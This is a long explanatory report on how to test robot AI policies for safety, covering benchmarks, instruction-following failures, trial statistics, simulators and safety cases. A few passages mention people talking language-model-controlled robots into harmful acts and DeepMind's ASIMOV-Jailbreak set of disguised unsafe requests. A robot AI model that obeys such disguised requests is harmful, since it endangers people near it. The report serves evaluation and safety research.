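Ranking policies by success rate alone can lead a company to release the worse one. Suppose policy A finishes 95 of 100 unloads but brings a blade within ten centimetres of someone's hand in 6 of them, while policy B finishes 88 and never brings a blade that close, because it waits whenever somebody reaches in. A has the higher success rate. Testers should score completion and safety separately, so that each run is recorded as finished safely, finished unsafely, unfinished but safe, or unfinished and unsafe. They have to set the limits for "unsafe" before the runs start, because afterwards it is tempting to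 decide that four centimetres was safe enough.

Surveys of the field also distinguish robustness from safety. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as maintaining task performance under disturbances and safety as keeping risks within stated limits. It adds that a sequence of successful motions doesn't establish that a robot has washed a cup, since cleanliness needs its own criterion. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that unsafe behaviour can persist while the task nominally succeeds. It finds a shortage of safety benchmarks made for robots that handle objects, and warns against reading general robustness results as direct evidence of safety.

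That warning applies to most of the experiments below, because a robot that fetches the wrong object has not necessarily endangered anyone. But following the wrong instruction is on the hazard list, and these experiments are the best published evidence of how easily it happens.

### What changes in objects, positions and wording reveal

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Recent models average well above 90% on it, according to *RageVLA* (2026), so it no longer separates good policies from mediocre ones. A variant called LIBERO-PRO keeps the scenes but changes one of five things at a time: the look of the objects, their starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the table. *RageVLA* reports that strong models collapse under two of these changes, and it isolates new positions and new tasks in its own comparison. It attributes the collapse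 to models having learned to replay trajectories, which works well as long as objects start where they did during training.

In the kitchen example, changing one factor at a time would also take 16 runs, one in a standard kitchen and 15 with a single change each. But those runs would cover only 70 of the 160 pairs, because two unusual levels never occur together. The advantage is that the tester knows which change caused a failure, whereas a failed run from the all-pairs plan could have several possible causes. A sensible team would probably use the all-pairs plan to find failures and single changes to identify their causes.

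*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of instructions, lighting, background, sensor noise and the layout of objects. In one failure, a model misjudges where the target is after the camera shifts. In another, the instruction describes the target as a dark-coloured dish, and a model reaches for the cookies.

Scores on this variant vary a lot between models. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists an overall success rate of 84.6% for π0.5, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence, and 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, a model with openly available weights. Sensor noise alone lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 20.4 percentage points and that of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, by 14.8. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a newer policy that predicts how the scene will change as well as what to do. It reports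 higher scores of 98.2% without changes, 96.2% from unfamiliar starting poses and 91.2% with reworded instructions, but says that the method does not by itself resolve changed viewpoints or large rearrangements. Changed viewpoints are the main concern for the dishwasher robot, because a humanoid changes its own viewpoint every time it bends down to the lower rack.

A model can score well on such tasks while barely using the instruction. If a scene contains one bowl and one plate, there is only one sensible thing to do, and the sentence adds nothing. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure how much the instruction matters by the uncertainty about the task $T$ that remains once one knows the starting scene $S$:

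$$H(T \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(T \mid S)}\right].$$

Here $P(T \mid S)$ is the share of training demonstrations in scene $S$ that show task $T$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all demonstrations.

This comes to 0.880 bits for LIBERO, less than the answer to one yes-or-no question, and 3.782 bits for their own simulated scenes, about the same as choosing among 14 equally likely tasks. In most of these scenes the same objects allow 16 different tasks, so a policy has to use the sentence to pick the task its user wants.

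The group trained nine policies further on 3,750 demonstrations and tested them under four conditions: familiar scenes, swapped objects, new combinations of familiar words, and both changes together. It scored intent (whether the policy went for the right thing) separately from execution, so a clumsy grasp of the correct object would not count as a misunderstanding. A fifth of the score depended on the policy doing nothing unrelated after it finished. The table gives intent scores, in percent, for instructions about spatial relations, such as picking up the block to the left of another. GR00T N1.6 is a model from NVIDIA.

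| Policy | Familiar scene | Objects swapped | New word combinations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 |
| π0 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 15.7 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 71.4 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 36.0 |

π0 and GR00T N1.6 scored zero, which suggests that they kept reaching for the place where the object used to be, since a policy that guessed would sometimes be right. π0.5 made some use of the instruction, because its score in familiar scenes fell from 99.1% to 16.0% when the instruction was blank. It seems to have used each sentence partly as a label for a remembered motion. In a kitchen, a policy like that could grasp the knife when asked for "the cup to the left of the knife", if somebody had loaded the rack the other way round.

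Oddly, the last column shows that two of the policies did better with both changes than with swapped objects alone. Guo and colleagues say that the levels are not strictly ordered by difficulty, and the tasks differ between levels. Test planners can't use results from single changes to predict how a policy will handle a combination, because it may do better or worse than those results suggest.

These results may not generalize. They describe versions that one laboratory trained on its own data, in simulation, and a company's own version may do better. Guo and colleagues mention that a later model in the series, π0.7, reportedly follows instructions better after training on more diverse data. In their small trial on a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 runs on instructions from its training and in 6 of 40 on new ones, though the two sets of instructions were not matched for difficulty.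 But doubling the demonstrations for one type of scene, from 25 to 50 per task, left the gap between familiar and recombined instructions at about 55 points, so collecting more of the same data would probably not have closed it.

In *VLA-REPLICA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven policies on a real robot arm. Their set-up costs about $1,050 and stands in a photographer's light box, so that other laboratories can copy the lighting and camera angles. They trained the policies on 500 demonstrations of ten tasks and ran each policy once in each of 90 scenes, 50 that resembled the training and 40 with new colours, shapes or numbers of repetitions. π0.5 had the highest success rate in both sets, with 54% in the familiar scenes and 35% in the changed ones. Two of the ten tasks had no changed version. On the other eight, π0.5 succeeded in 22 of 40 familiar scenes and 14 of 40 changed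 ones.

Policies coped better with new colours and shapes than with a new number of repetitions. Policies trained to shake a pepper pot once or three times kept shaking when asked to do it twice, and never put it down. The same failure with a kettle could injure someone, and a tester who varied only colours would have missed it. When somebody with no experience of the benchmark built a second copy of the rig elsewhere, π0.5 scored 68% on five familiar tasks, compared with 72% on the original. With 25 runs on each rig, that is a difference of one run, so the results seem to hold in a different laboratory.

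The team can use these findings to choose levels for the kitchen. It can spend less time testing plates of different colours and more time moving the rack, rewording requests, changing the camera's height and asking for "two glasses, then stop".

### Whether a model recognises danger

The benchmarks above do not test for dangers such as a knife near someone's hand. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has built a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV that covers such dangers. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version. It tests what the laboratory calls semantic safety, the many common-sense rules of living among people. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) gives the example that a robot should not point a knife at a person. The model is given a scene or a written description, classifies something as safe or unsafe, and scores a point if its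 answer matches that of human judges.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues published the second version in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). Typical facts it covers are that a box may be too heavy to lift, or that nobody should hand hot coffee to a child. It has three parts:

- written scenarios based on hospital injury reports, with questions such as which injury is most likely to follow
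- images that come with an operating limit for the robot
- videos of situations that could lead to an injury

Real injuries are a good starting point for a hazard list because hospital records include accidents that engineers wouldn't think of. But those records can't include accidents that only robots cause, such as an arm going limp when the network drops. Google's own models generated the test's text, pictures and videos, so a Google model taking the test may share blind spots with the model that wrote it.

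A bigger problem is that a robot can move unsafely even when its model answers questions correctly. Guo and colleagues asked the part of π0.5 that processes images and text 20 questions about objects, colours and positions, and it got 3 right. In about half the runs where it had answered correctly, the robot still did the wrong thing. They then built a policy around a stronger network, which had answered 19 of the 20 correctly. That policy's intent score was 67.9% in familiar scenes and 6.3% after the objects had swapped places. So a policy can reach for the wrong object even when the network it is built on can correctly locate the knife. DeepMind's larger systems may be less prone to this weakness, but a high ASIMOV score would not show whether they are.

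DeepMind's design partly answers this objection by splitting the work. In the July 2026 version, a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 reads the scene, plans the steps and calls on a separate VLA to move the robot. The reasoning model's card lists text as its only output (Google DeepMind, 2026), but its answers still matter if it can veto an action in time. A newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing this. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says the benchmark measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls (requests to run a function) from a VLA, whether it can predict that a task is impossible, and whether it asks for human help when unsure. Testers would still need to check on the robot itself that a refusal stops the arm before it reaches the hand.

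All of this assumes that the user means well. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* report that people have talked robots controlled by language models into harmful acts. A hazard-based plan therefore needs some requests that disguise a dangerous act as harmless, as well as ordinary misunderstandings.

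### What developers publish about their own tests

DeepMind announced its newest robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026. It tested the model on more than 200 laboratory tasks. At two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid running the model sorted metal brackets into trays with 96% success, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). These results measure the model's ability, but the 4% failure rate doesn't distinguish between a bracket placed in the wrong slot and one thrown off the line.

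In separate safety results, safe task completion rose by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people with a new method that checks the robot's reasoning while it acts. Infobae gives no starting rate, so the figures are hard to use. If they are relative increases, 43% could mean a rise from 40 safe completions in 100 to 57, or from 65 to 93. A factory might accept 93 in 100 with a fence around the robot, but 57 is a reason to keep it in the laboratory. "Safe completion" also combines two outcomes that the dishwasher team kept separate, so a robot that stopped for a person and never finished might count the same as one that hit the person.

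DeepMind also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a public set of requests that disguise unsafe acts. Press accounts of the results disagree. Infobae reports that the system resisted 99.5% of the requests with Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest large model, supervising the robot, up from 82% for ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relays Ars Technica, gives 98.8%, up from 73.5%, on 1,500 requests. The two sets of figures may come from different parts of the test. Both show a large improvement, but some requests still got through, about 18 of 1,500 at the 98.8% rate.

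University groups have been able to train and run Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 themselves, but DeepMind's new model is available only to partner companies.

| Model | Test | Who ran it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Safe completion near obstacles and people | Google DeepMind | Starting rate, number of runs, what the unsafe runs looked like |
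| Gemini Robotics 2.5 with Gemini 4 Argon | ASIMOV-Jailbreak, 1,500 requests | Google DeepMind | Which set of scores is right; what the arm would have done |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Safety limits, people nearby, ASIMOV-Agentic | Google DeepMind | Parada gives no scores and refers to a separate safety report |
| π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 | Instruction following in four types of scene | Guo and colleagues | Whether any of the mistakes would injure someone |
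| π0.5 | 90 scenes on a real arm | Huang and colleagues | The same |

DeepMind thus tests its own work for danger, while the independent groups test for something else. An independent test of danger on a real robot is still missing. Part of it would be easy to arrange, because DeepMind offers ER 2 to outside developers and has published the ASIMOV-Jailbreak requests. Anyone could repeat that comparison for the older model and find out which newspaper reported the right number.

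Of the seven dishwasher hazards, DeepMind's published tests seem to cover dangerous settings and contact with people best. Parada reports that the reasoning model has become better at detecting people nearby and at stopping the robot safely if someone gets too close. The same announcement introduced walking and crouching under the VLA's control, but it describes no tests of falls, failed sensors or a lost connection. UA.News reports that version 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which makes testing for a lost connection more pressing, because a humanoid that loses its connection mid-step must still control its legs safely.

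A buyer comparing humanoids from Figure, 1X, Tesla and Unitree would want the same facts about each: which hazards the company tested, on which robot body, in how many runs, who counted the results, and what happened in the runs that went wrong. It helps to separate training statistics from test results. Figure's count of simulated environments, for example, describes how its controller was trained, not how often the finished robot steps on someone's foot.

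Even an excellent report on a model would leave the assembled robot untested. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card*, written for an earlier model, recommends combining the policy with a reasoning model and hardware-specific safety controllers. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, which together stop most accidents. This works only if the layers fail under different conditions. If the policy, the reasoning model and the person detector all depend on one camera, steam from the dishwasher can make all three fail at once. The tester can check for this by fogging the complete robot's camera lens while somebody holds a padded dummy hand over the rack.

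## Running enough trials to support a claim

If a tester fogs a robot's camera lens once and the arm stops short of a dummy hand, a buyer still doesn't know how often the arm will fail to stop. The more runs a robot completes without a failure, the lower the failure rate the maker can credibly claim. Supporting a claim about serious injuries would take more runs than most companies could manage before release.

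### What 20 successes in 20 trials establish

If the arm stops in time in all 20 fogged-lens trials, its true failure rate could still be one in ten. A robot with that failure rate has about a 12% chance of getting through 20 trials without a failure. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well.

The exact version, the Clopper-Pearson interval, comes directly from the probabilities of each possible score. For $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the lower limit $p_L$ is the true rate at which a score of $s$ or higher would have only a 2.5% chance. The upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which a score of $s$ or lower would have a 2.5% chance:

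$$\sum_{k=s}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{n-k}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{s}\binom{n}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{n-k}=0.025.$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to arrange $k$ successes among $n$ trials. With 20 successes in 20 trials, the first sum has a single term, so $p_L^{20} = 0.025$ and $p_L = 0.025^{1/20} \approx 0.83$. The upper limit is 100%. The perfect score is therefore compatible with a robot that fails to stop about one time in six.

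The 95% means that if testers calculate such intervals for many robots, at least 95% of the intervals will contain the true rate for the robot tested. It doesn't mean that this particular robot's true rate has a 95% chance of being inside its interval.

The interval around a measured success rate narrows slowly as trials are added. Nine successes in ten trials give an interval from 56% to almost 100%. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that a 90% success rate over 70 trials has an interval from 80.5% to 95.9%. At the same success rate, 1,030 trials, about 15 times as many, give an interval about a quarter as wide, from 88.0% to 91.8%.

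### Telling a better policy from a lucky one

A developer who compares a new policy with an old one can make two mistakes. One is to declare a difference when there isn't one, and the usual limit on that risk, the significance level, is 5%. The other is to miss a real difference. Power is the chance of detecting it, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. If the true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, with average $\bar{p}$, each policy needs about

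$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

trials. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. For rates of 60% and 70%, the formula gives 356 trials per policy, or 712 in total. A gap of 20 points, between 60% and 80%, takes only about 82 per policy, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the gap.

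Small differences between high success rates also take many trials to detect. Telling 96% from 98% takes roughly 1,140 trials per policy. Recent models score in that range on LIBERO, so a two-point lead there could easily be luck unless each model was run that many times.

Pairing trials, so that both policies start from the same arrangements of objects, reduces the number of trials needed. Only the arrangements on which one policy succeeds and the other fails help to show which is better. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of learned control for robot hands, calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point gap in success rate if the policies disagree on 30% of the starts. With the same assumption, a 10-point gap takes about 234 pairs. The 30% is a guess, since papers rarely report how often two policies disagree.

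### Harm that has not happened yet

Serious injuries should be so rare that a test series contains none. Suppose a robot hurts nobody in $n$ trials. If the true chance of harm per trial is $p$, then a clean record has probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

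This is the rule of three. It puts the whole 5% at one end because the concern is that the robot may be less safe than the trials suggest. The interval for 20 successes put 2.5% at each end, so its limit was slightly more conservative. After a hundred trials without harm, we can conclude only that the harm rate is probably below 3%.

The rule also works for hours of operation. At a rate of $\lambda$ injuries per hour, the chance of no injury in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda = 3/T$. A company that wants to show that its robot injures people no more than once per million operating hours therefore needs 3 million hours without an injury. A fleet of 100 robots running 20 hours a day accumulates 2,000 hours a day, so it would need 1,500 days, or just over four years.

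Even a robot ten times safer than the target has a 26% chance of injuring someone during the 3 million hours and so failing the test. After one injury, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. A policy update can also make the earlier hours irrelevant, because the robot was running the old weights. Few developers would leave a policy unchanged for four years. Google DeepMind, for example, announced a successor to its July 2026 robot model in November.

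Before release, a company can test for such a low injury rate by staging the dangerous situation, because it can't establish the rate by waiting for injuries. If a hand enters the arm's path once in 100 working hours, keeping contacts below one per million hours means the robot may fail to stop for at most one hand in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this takes 30,000 staged trials without contact. AutoEval, an automated test bench for a small robot arm, completed about 850 runs in 24 hours, according to Abuelsamen. At that pace, 30,000 trials would take about five weeks. But if the estimate of once in 100 hours is wrong and people reach in every ten hours, the injury rate could be ten times as high.

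Testing the policy and its safety layer separately reduces the amount of testing further. If the policy issues no dangerous command in 3,000 hours, and the separate stop works in all of 3,000 tests, the two upper limits multiply to one harmful event per million hours, with a combined confidence of at least 90%. But multiplying is correct only if the stop is as reliable when the policy has gone wrong as it is otherwise. Fog on a camera that both use would break that assumption. Operating hours from early deployment can lower the limit further, but by then the robot is already working around the public.

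### How many trials laboratories run

Published studies are far from these numbers. Of the 113 papers on robot hands that Abuelsamen examined, 89 report an experiment on a real robot, and 70 of those state how many trials they ran. The other 19 give success rates without the number of trials, so a reader can't calculate an interval for them.

Thirty-nine papers give the number of trials for each success rate. The median is 15, and the most common number is 10. Another 24 papers give only a total, between 12 and 750, and the rest don't make clear what they counted. Twelve successes in 15 trials give an exact 95% confidence interval of 52% to 96%, so the policy could be mediocre or excellent. Reporting has improved slightly, from three fifths of papers before 2025 to two thirds since, but the typical number of trials has not risen since 2024.

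These counts are lower bounds because Abuelsamen read the papers with the help of a language model, and a number the model missed looks the same as one the paper left out. The survey covers only work on robot hands with several fingers, so reporting may be better or worse in work on other kinds of robot.

### The Toyota study

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute, is an example of a more careful evaluation. The team tested whether a policy does better at one task if it has first learned from many others. They trained a general policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, tuned copies of it to single tasks, and compared these with policies trained from scratch on one task each.

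The evaluation consisted of 1,800 trials on real two-armed robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. Each policy ran 50 times on each real task under each condition, and usually 200 times in simulation. Tasks ranged from moving a kiwi fruit to coring and slicing an apple. Some trials repeated the training conditions, while others used unfamiliar objects or a different robot station.

The team grouped the real trials into bundles. Within each bundle, every policy ran once from the same starting arrangement, in random order, so a change in the afternoon light would affect all the policies about equally. The operator didn't know which policy was running. Between runs, the operator restored the arrangement by matching the live camera picture to a transparent overlay of the intended scene.

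Evaluators also answered yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs, including some from earlier rounds. They disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of them, and with 6.3% of the answers overall.

The tuned general policy did better than the one trained from scratch when the team pooled the tasks, but results on single tasks were less clear. In simulation, its success rate was significantly higher on 3 of 16 tasks under familiar conditions and on 10 of 16 under changed conditions. On the five difficult real tasks, success rates distinguished the policies on two, while the share of completed steps distinguished them on four. By the formula above, when success rates are near 50%, 50 trials per policy reliably detect only gaps of about 28 percentage points or more, and 200 trials detect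 gaps of about 14 or more. Finding no difference on one task is therefore weak evidence that the policies are equally good.

After the evaluation, the team found an error in the code that rescales measurements, such as hand positions, to a common range before training. The code had rescaled some of them with the settings for a different source of data. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the team ran a smaller comparison in simulation. Correcting the error made little difference under familiar conditions but improved the policy under changed ones. The 1,800 real trials had therefore tested a flawed version of the general policy and probably understated what a correct one could do. Confidence intervals don't account for an error like this, which affects every trial, because they cover only chance variation.

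The success rates also need careful interpretation because the team made the tasks hard on purpose. It aimed for about 50% success, since policies that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail are difficult to compare. It avoided changes that would make most runs fail for the same reason. Avoiding such changes makes sense when ranking policies, but a safety tester should look for them.

### When a hundred trials are worth fewer

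The formulas above assume that trials are independent, so that one result has no connection with the next except through the robot's true success rate. Trials on the same afternoon share the light, the battery, the wear on the fingertips and the operator. If testers run $m$ trials per session, and results within a session have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ trials contain about as much information as

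$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A hundred trials in ten sessions of ten, with a correlation of 0.2, are worth about 36. Spreading the trials over more days and robots helps more than adding runs to the same afternoon.

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured how much scores vary when a test is repeated. He tested a low-cost arm on putting a green ball in a basket from ten fixed arrangements, and in 12 cases he tested the same trained policy twice. The two scores differed by an average of 2 successes out of 10, which is about what chance alone would produce. For one type of policy, however, repeated scores varied about twice as much as they should if trials were independent, so 100 of its trials may give only as much information as about 45 independent ones. One of these policies scored 7 out of 10, and then 2 out of 10 six days later. This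 extra variation could still be due to chance, because there were few repeats.

Retraining adds another source of variation. Cowling trained a model called SmolVLA four times on the same 50 demonstrations, changing only the random numbers, and the four versions succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 trials. The main difference seemed to be how often the arm started moving. A company that retrains a policy therefore can't assume that earlier test results apply to the new version, even if the data and code are the same.

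The choice of starting positions can change a success rate more than the choice of policy. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which two policies folded a T-shirt from five starting positions, with overall success rates of 72% and 80%. Both always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had started from the easy positions more often, it could have looked far better than the other.

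Repeating trials from the same five positions makes the success rate for those positions more precise but gives very little information about other positions. The same applies to objects. Abuelsamen estimates that a claim about unfamiliar objects needs about 93 different objects to be accurate to within ten percentage points. Forty of the surveyed papers report how many objects they used, and half of those used ten or fewer.

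Fixed positions are still useful for detecting that something has changed. After Kress-Gazit and colleagues reorganized their laboratory, a shirt-folding policy that had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four of the positions failed in all 8 new trials from the same four. If nothing had changed, a drop that large would occur by chance only about once in 500 times. A maker could use one fixed set of positions to detect such changes and draw new ones at random to estimate how well the robot works.

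People who judge the runs introduce errors too. Three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two counted the run as a failure and one as a success. The researchers recommend writing down the criteria beforehand and having someone other than their author apply them, to expose ambiguous wording. They also recommend that the person who recorded the demonstrations not judge the runs, since that person knows how to set up the scene so that the robot succeeds.

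Cowling did both jobs himself and knew which model was running. When he compared his score sheet with the recordings, he found errors in 27 of 1,340 runs. He changed 16 successes to failures and six failures to successes. Ten of these changes came from pairs of rows entered in the wrong order. If each pair had swapped a success and a failure, 11 of the remaining scoring errors favoured the robot and one went against it. This suggests that he scored optimistically, though the automatic checks may have been better at catching false successes, such as runs in which the arm never moved.

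### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A team that fixes the number of trials in advance may keep running the robot long after the answer is obvious. But stopping as soon as an ordinary test gives a significant result makes false positives more likely. If two policies are equally good and a team checks a 5% test ten times at regular intervals, it has roughly a 19% chance of declaring a winner at some point.

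A sequential test lets the team check after every trial without raising the error rate. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed one for comparing robot policies. Tests of this kind work like a series of bets that the new policy is better. A simple version goes as follows:

1. Before the first run, the team fixes the scoring rules, an error rate of 5% and the largest number of pairs it can afford. It starts with an imaginary stake of $W_0 = 1$.
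2. It runs both policies from the same starting position, in random order, and subtracts the old policy's score from the new one's. The difference $d_i$ lies between −1 and 1.
3. It updates the stake to $W_i = W_{i-1}(1+\lambda d_i)$, where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction it bets.
4. If the stake reaches 20, the team stops and declares the new policy better. If it runs out of pairs first, it draws no conclusion.

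With $\lambda = 0.6$, the stake is multiplied by 1.6 when only the new policy succeeds, by 0.4 when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. If the new policy is no better, these bets lose money or break even on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake will ever reach 20 times its starting value is then at most 1 in 20. This limit covers the whole experiment, so the team can check the results as often as it likes. It can also change $\lambda$ between pairs, as long as it does so before seeing the next result.

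Partial credit makes the test faster. Suppose the new policy alone succeeds on 40% of the starts, the old policy alone succeeds on 10%, and they tie on the rest. The stake reaches 20 after roughly 31 pairs. If evaluators instead score the fraction of steps completed, and the new policy leads by 0.3 every time, 19 pairs are enough. The average lead is 0.3 in both cases, but the graded scores fluctuate less, whereas with pass/fail scoring each loss cancels the gain from almost two wins.

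Snyder and colleagues report needing up to 70% fewer trials than with fixed batches, and up to 50% fewer than with earlier sequential tests designed for success-or-failure results. Abuelsamen reports that the same approach saved about 45% of trials on real robots, and that one comparison took 80 trials with plain success rates but 18 with graded scores. The savings shrink as the policies become more alike, and a comparison of two equally good policies will normally run to the maximum number of trials. A team that stops at a lucky moment will also overestimate the new policy's lead, so it should report an interval designed for early stopping.

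Scoring completed steps doesn't measure danger, so the team could instead use a safety measurement, such as the closest distance between a knife and a dummy hand. That distance gives some information on every run, even if the two never touch.

For rare injuries, early stopping mostly helps to reject a robot. If the true rate were at the target of one injury per million hours, the chance of an injury in the first 50,000 hours, or 25 days for the fleet of 100 robots, would be about 5%. An injury in that time is therefore good evidence that the robot misses its target, but collecting evidence that it meets the target still takes four years.

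### Testing in several laboratories

One laboratory's trials all take place in its own rooms, however many it runs. RoboArena, a shared programme, compares policies at seven institutions. According to Abuelsamen, it has produced thousands of individual runs and hundreds of comparisons between pairs of policies, in which the evaluators do not know which policy is which. A policy that wins there has performed well with more than one set of tables, cameras and operators.

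Pairwise results can rank policies but don't measure how often each one fails. The best of seven policies might still drop one glass in five. Abuelsamen also criticizes RoboArena for publishing neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. The intervals would have to allow for differences between institutions. If a policy does well in six laboratories and badly in the seventh, thousands of runs in the first six can't show how it will do in an eighth.

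VLA-REPLICA takes the opposite approach and keeps the conditions identical, which shows whether other groups can reproduce a result. Another group rebuilt its low-cost rig and got nearly the same result. A maker of home robots has more need for tests in different rooms, which show how far a result applies, because its customers' kitchens are all different.

### Simulators and learned world models

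A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight without risk of injury, but its success rates can be far from the real ones. In one case that Abuelsamen cites, the same policy succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and in 47 of 50 on the real arm. The Toyota team's policies also did better in reality than in simulation on two tasks. For one of them, turning a mug upright, the likely cause was a time limit that ended the simulated runs too early. The team had not yet explained the other result.

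Overestimating a policy's ability in simulation is more dangerous than underestimating it. NVIDIA warns that developers often train and test a policy on images from the same simulator, so a high score may only mean that the policy has memorized how that simulator looks. The company built RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks, partly to avoid this problem.

Matched real trials can correct a simulator. Abuelsamen describes a method by Badithela and colleagues in which a team runs the simulator many times and also runs the robot and the simulator from the same $n$ starting positions. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real success rate is

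$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - S_i),$$

where $S$ is 1 for a simulated success, $R$ is 1 for a real success, and both are 0 for a failure. The first term is the average over all $N$ simulated runs, and the second corrects for the simulator's error.

Suppose 10,000 simulated runs succeed 80% of the time. From 100 matched positions, the simulator succeeds 84 times and the real robot 66 times. Subtracting this 18-point gap from 80% gives an estimated real success rate of 62%. The estimate is lower than the robot's measured 66% because the simulator did better on these 100 positions than on the full set, which suggests they were slightly easy.

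Whether this saves any real trials depends on how often the robot and the simulator disagree on the same position. If the robot fails in 20 cases where the simulator succeeds, and succeeds in 2 where the simulator fails, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 119 real trials. If those numbers are 30 and 12, the robot and the simulator have the same success totals as before, but the correction varies so much that the team would do better to ignore the simulator. In general, simulation helps only when the differences $R_i - S_i$ vary less than the real results do. Abuelsamen reports savings of up to a quarter of the real trials when simulated and real results agree well, and none when they are unrelated.

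Even excellent agreement between simulated and real success is little evidence about rare harm. If a robot injures someone once in 10,000 runs because a wet glass slips in a way the simulator doesn't model, the simulator misses all ten injuries in 100,000 runs, but this changes its overall agreement with reality by at most 0.01 percentage points. Correcting the simulator's estimate with matched real runs doesn't solve the problem either. If none of the 100 matched runs causes harm, the harm rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, even if the simulator adds millions of harmless runs.

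Some researchers replace the hand-built simulator with a world model, a neural network that predicts video of what will happen after a given series of robot actions. Developers can test a policy inside the predicted video. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* that robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so world models have few examples of what happens when a gripper closes late or a hand arrives at the wrong angle. This matters for safety testing because such a model might show a hand picking up a cup that it would really have knocked over.

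To address this, they alter successful actions, for example by changing when the gripper opens, and have the model predict the consequences. No real video of these altered actions exists, so they use other methods to score whether the predicted motion follows the actions and looks physically plausible. They report that the resulting model is useful for evaluating policies. But a predicted video can look plausible and still be wrong, for example by showing a dropped glass landing on the counter when a real one would have landed on somebody's foot.

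A simulated failure is still useful because testers can repeat it on the real robot with a dummy in place of the person. They could also check how far to trust a world model when it predicts no failure by giving it the actions from real runs in which the robot dropped something and counting how often it predicts the drop.

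## Deciding whether a robot is ready for use

By the end of testing, a maker has some trials on real robots, many more simulated runs, a certificate for the emergency stop and perhaps a few hundred hours of operation at a customer's site. Someone must then decide whether this evidence is enough to put the robot beside people. Railways and developers of self-driving cars base such decisions on a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some robot makers have adopted the idea. Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoid robots, told a Senate committee that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data".

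### A safety case for a warehouse humanoid

Suppose a 70-kilogram humanoid will carry boxes of up to 10 kilograms from shelves to a belt while workers walk past. Its safety case starts with the claim that in aisles 4 to 6 of one warehouse, this model running version 12 of its policy will seriously injure someone no more than once per million operating hours. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) likewise ties every such claim to one configuration, body, environment and set of tasks.

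The argument divides the permitted risk among the ways the robot could hurt somebody. All the numbers here are invented.

| Part of the claim | Allowed per million hours | Evidence | Where it is thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot does not fall on anyone | 0.4 | 40 falls in 20,000 test hours; counts of how often workers come close | How badly a falling humanoid injures people |
| Its arms do not strike anyone hard | 0.3 | Certified scanner and stop; 3,000 staged approaches | The dummies stood upright, and none crouched behind a box |
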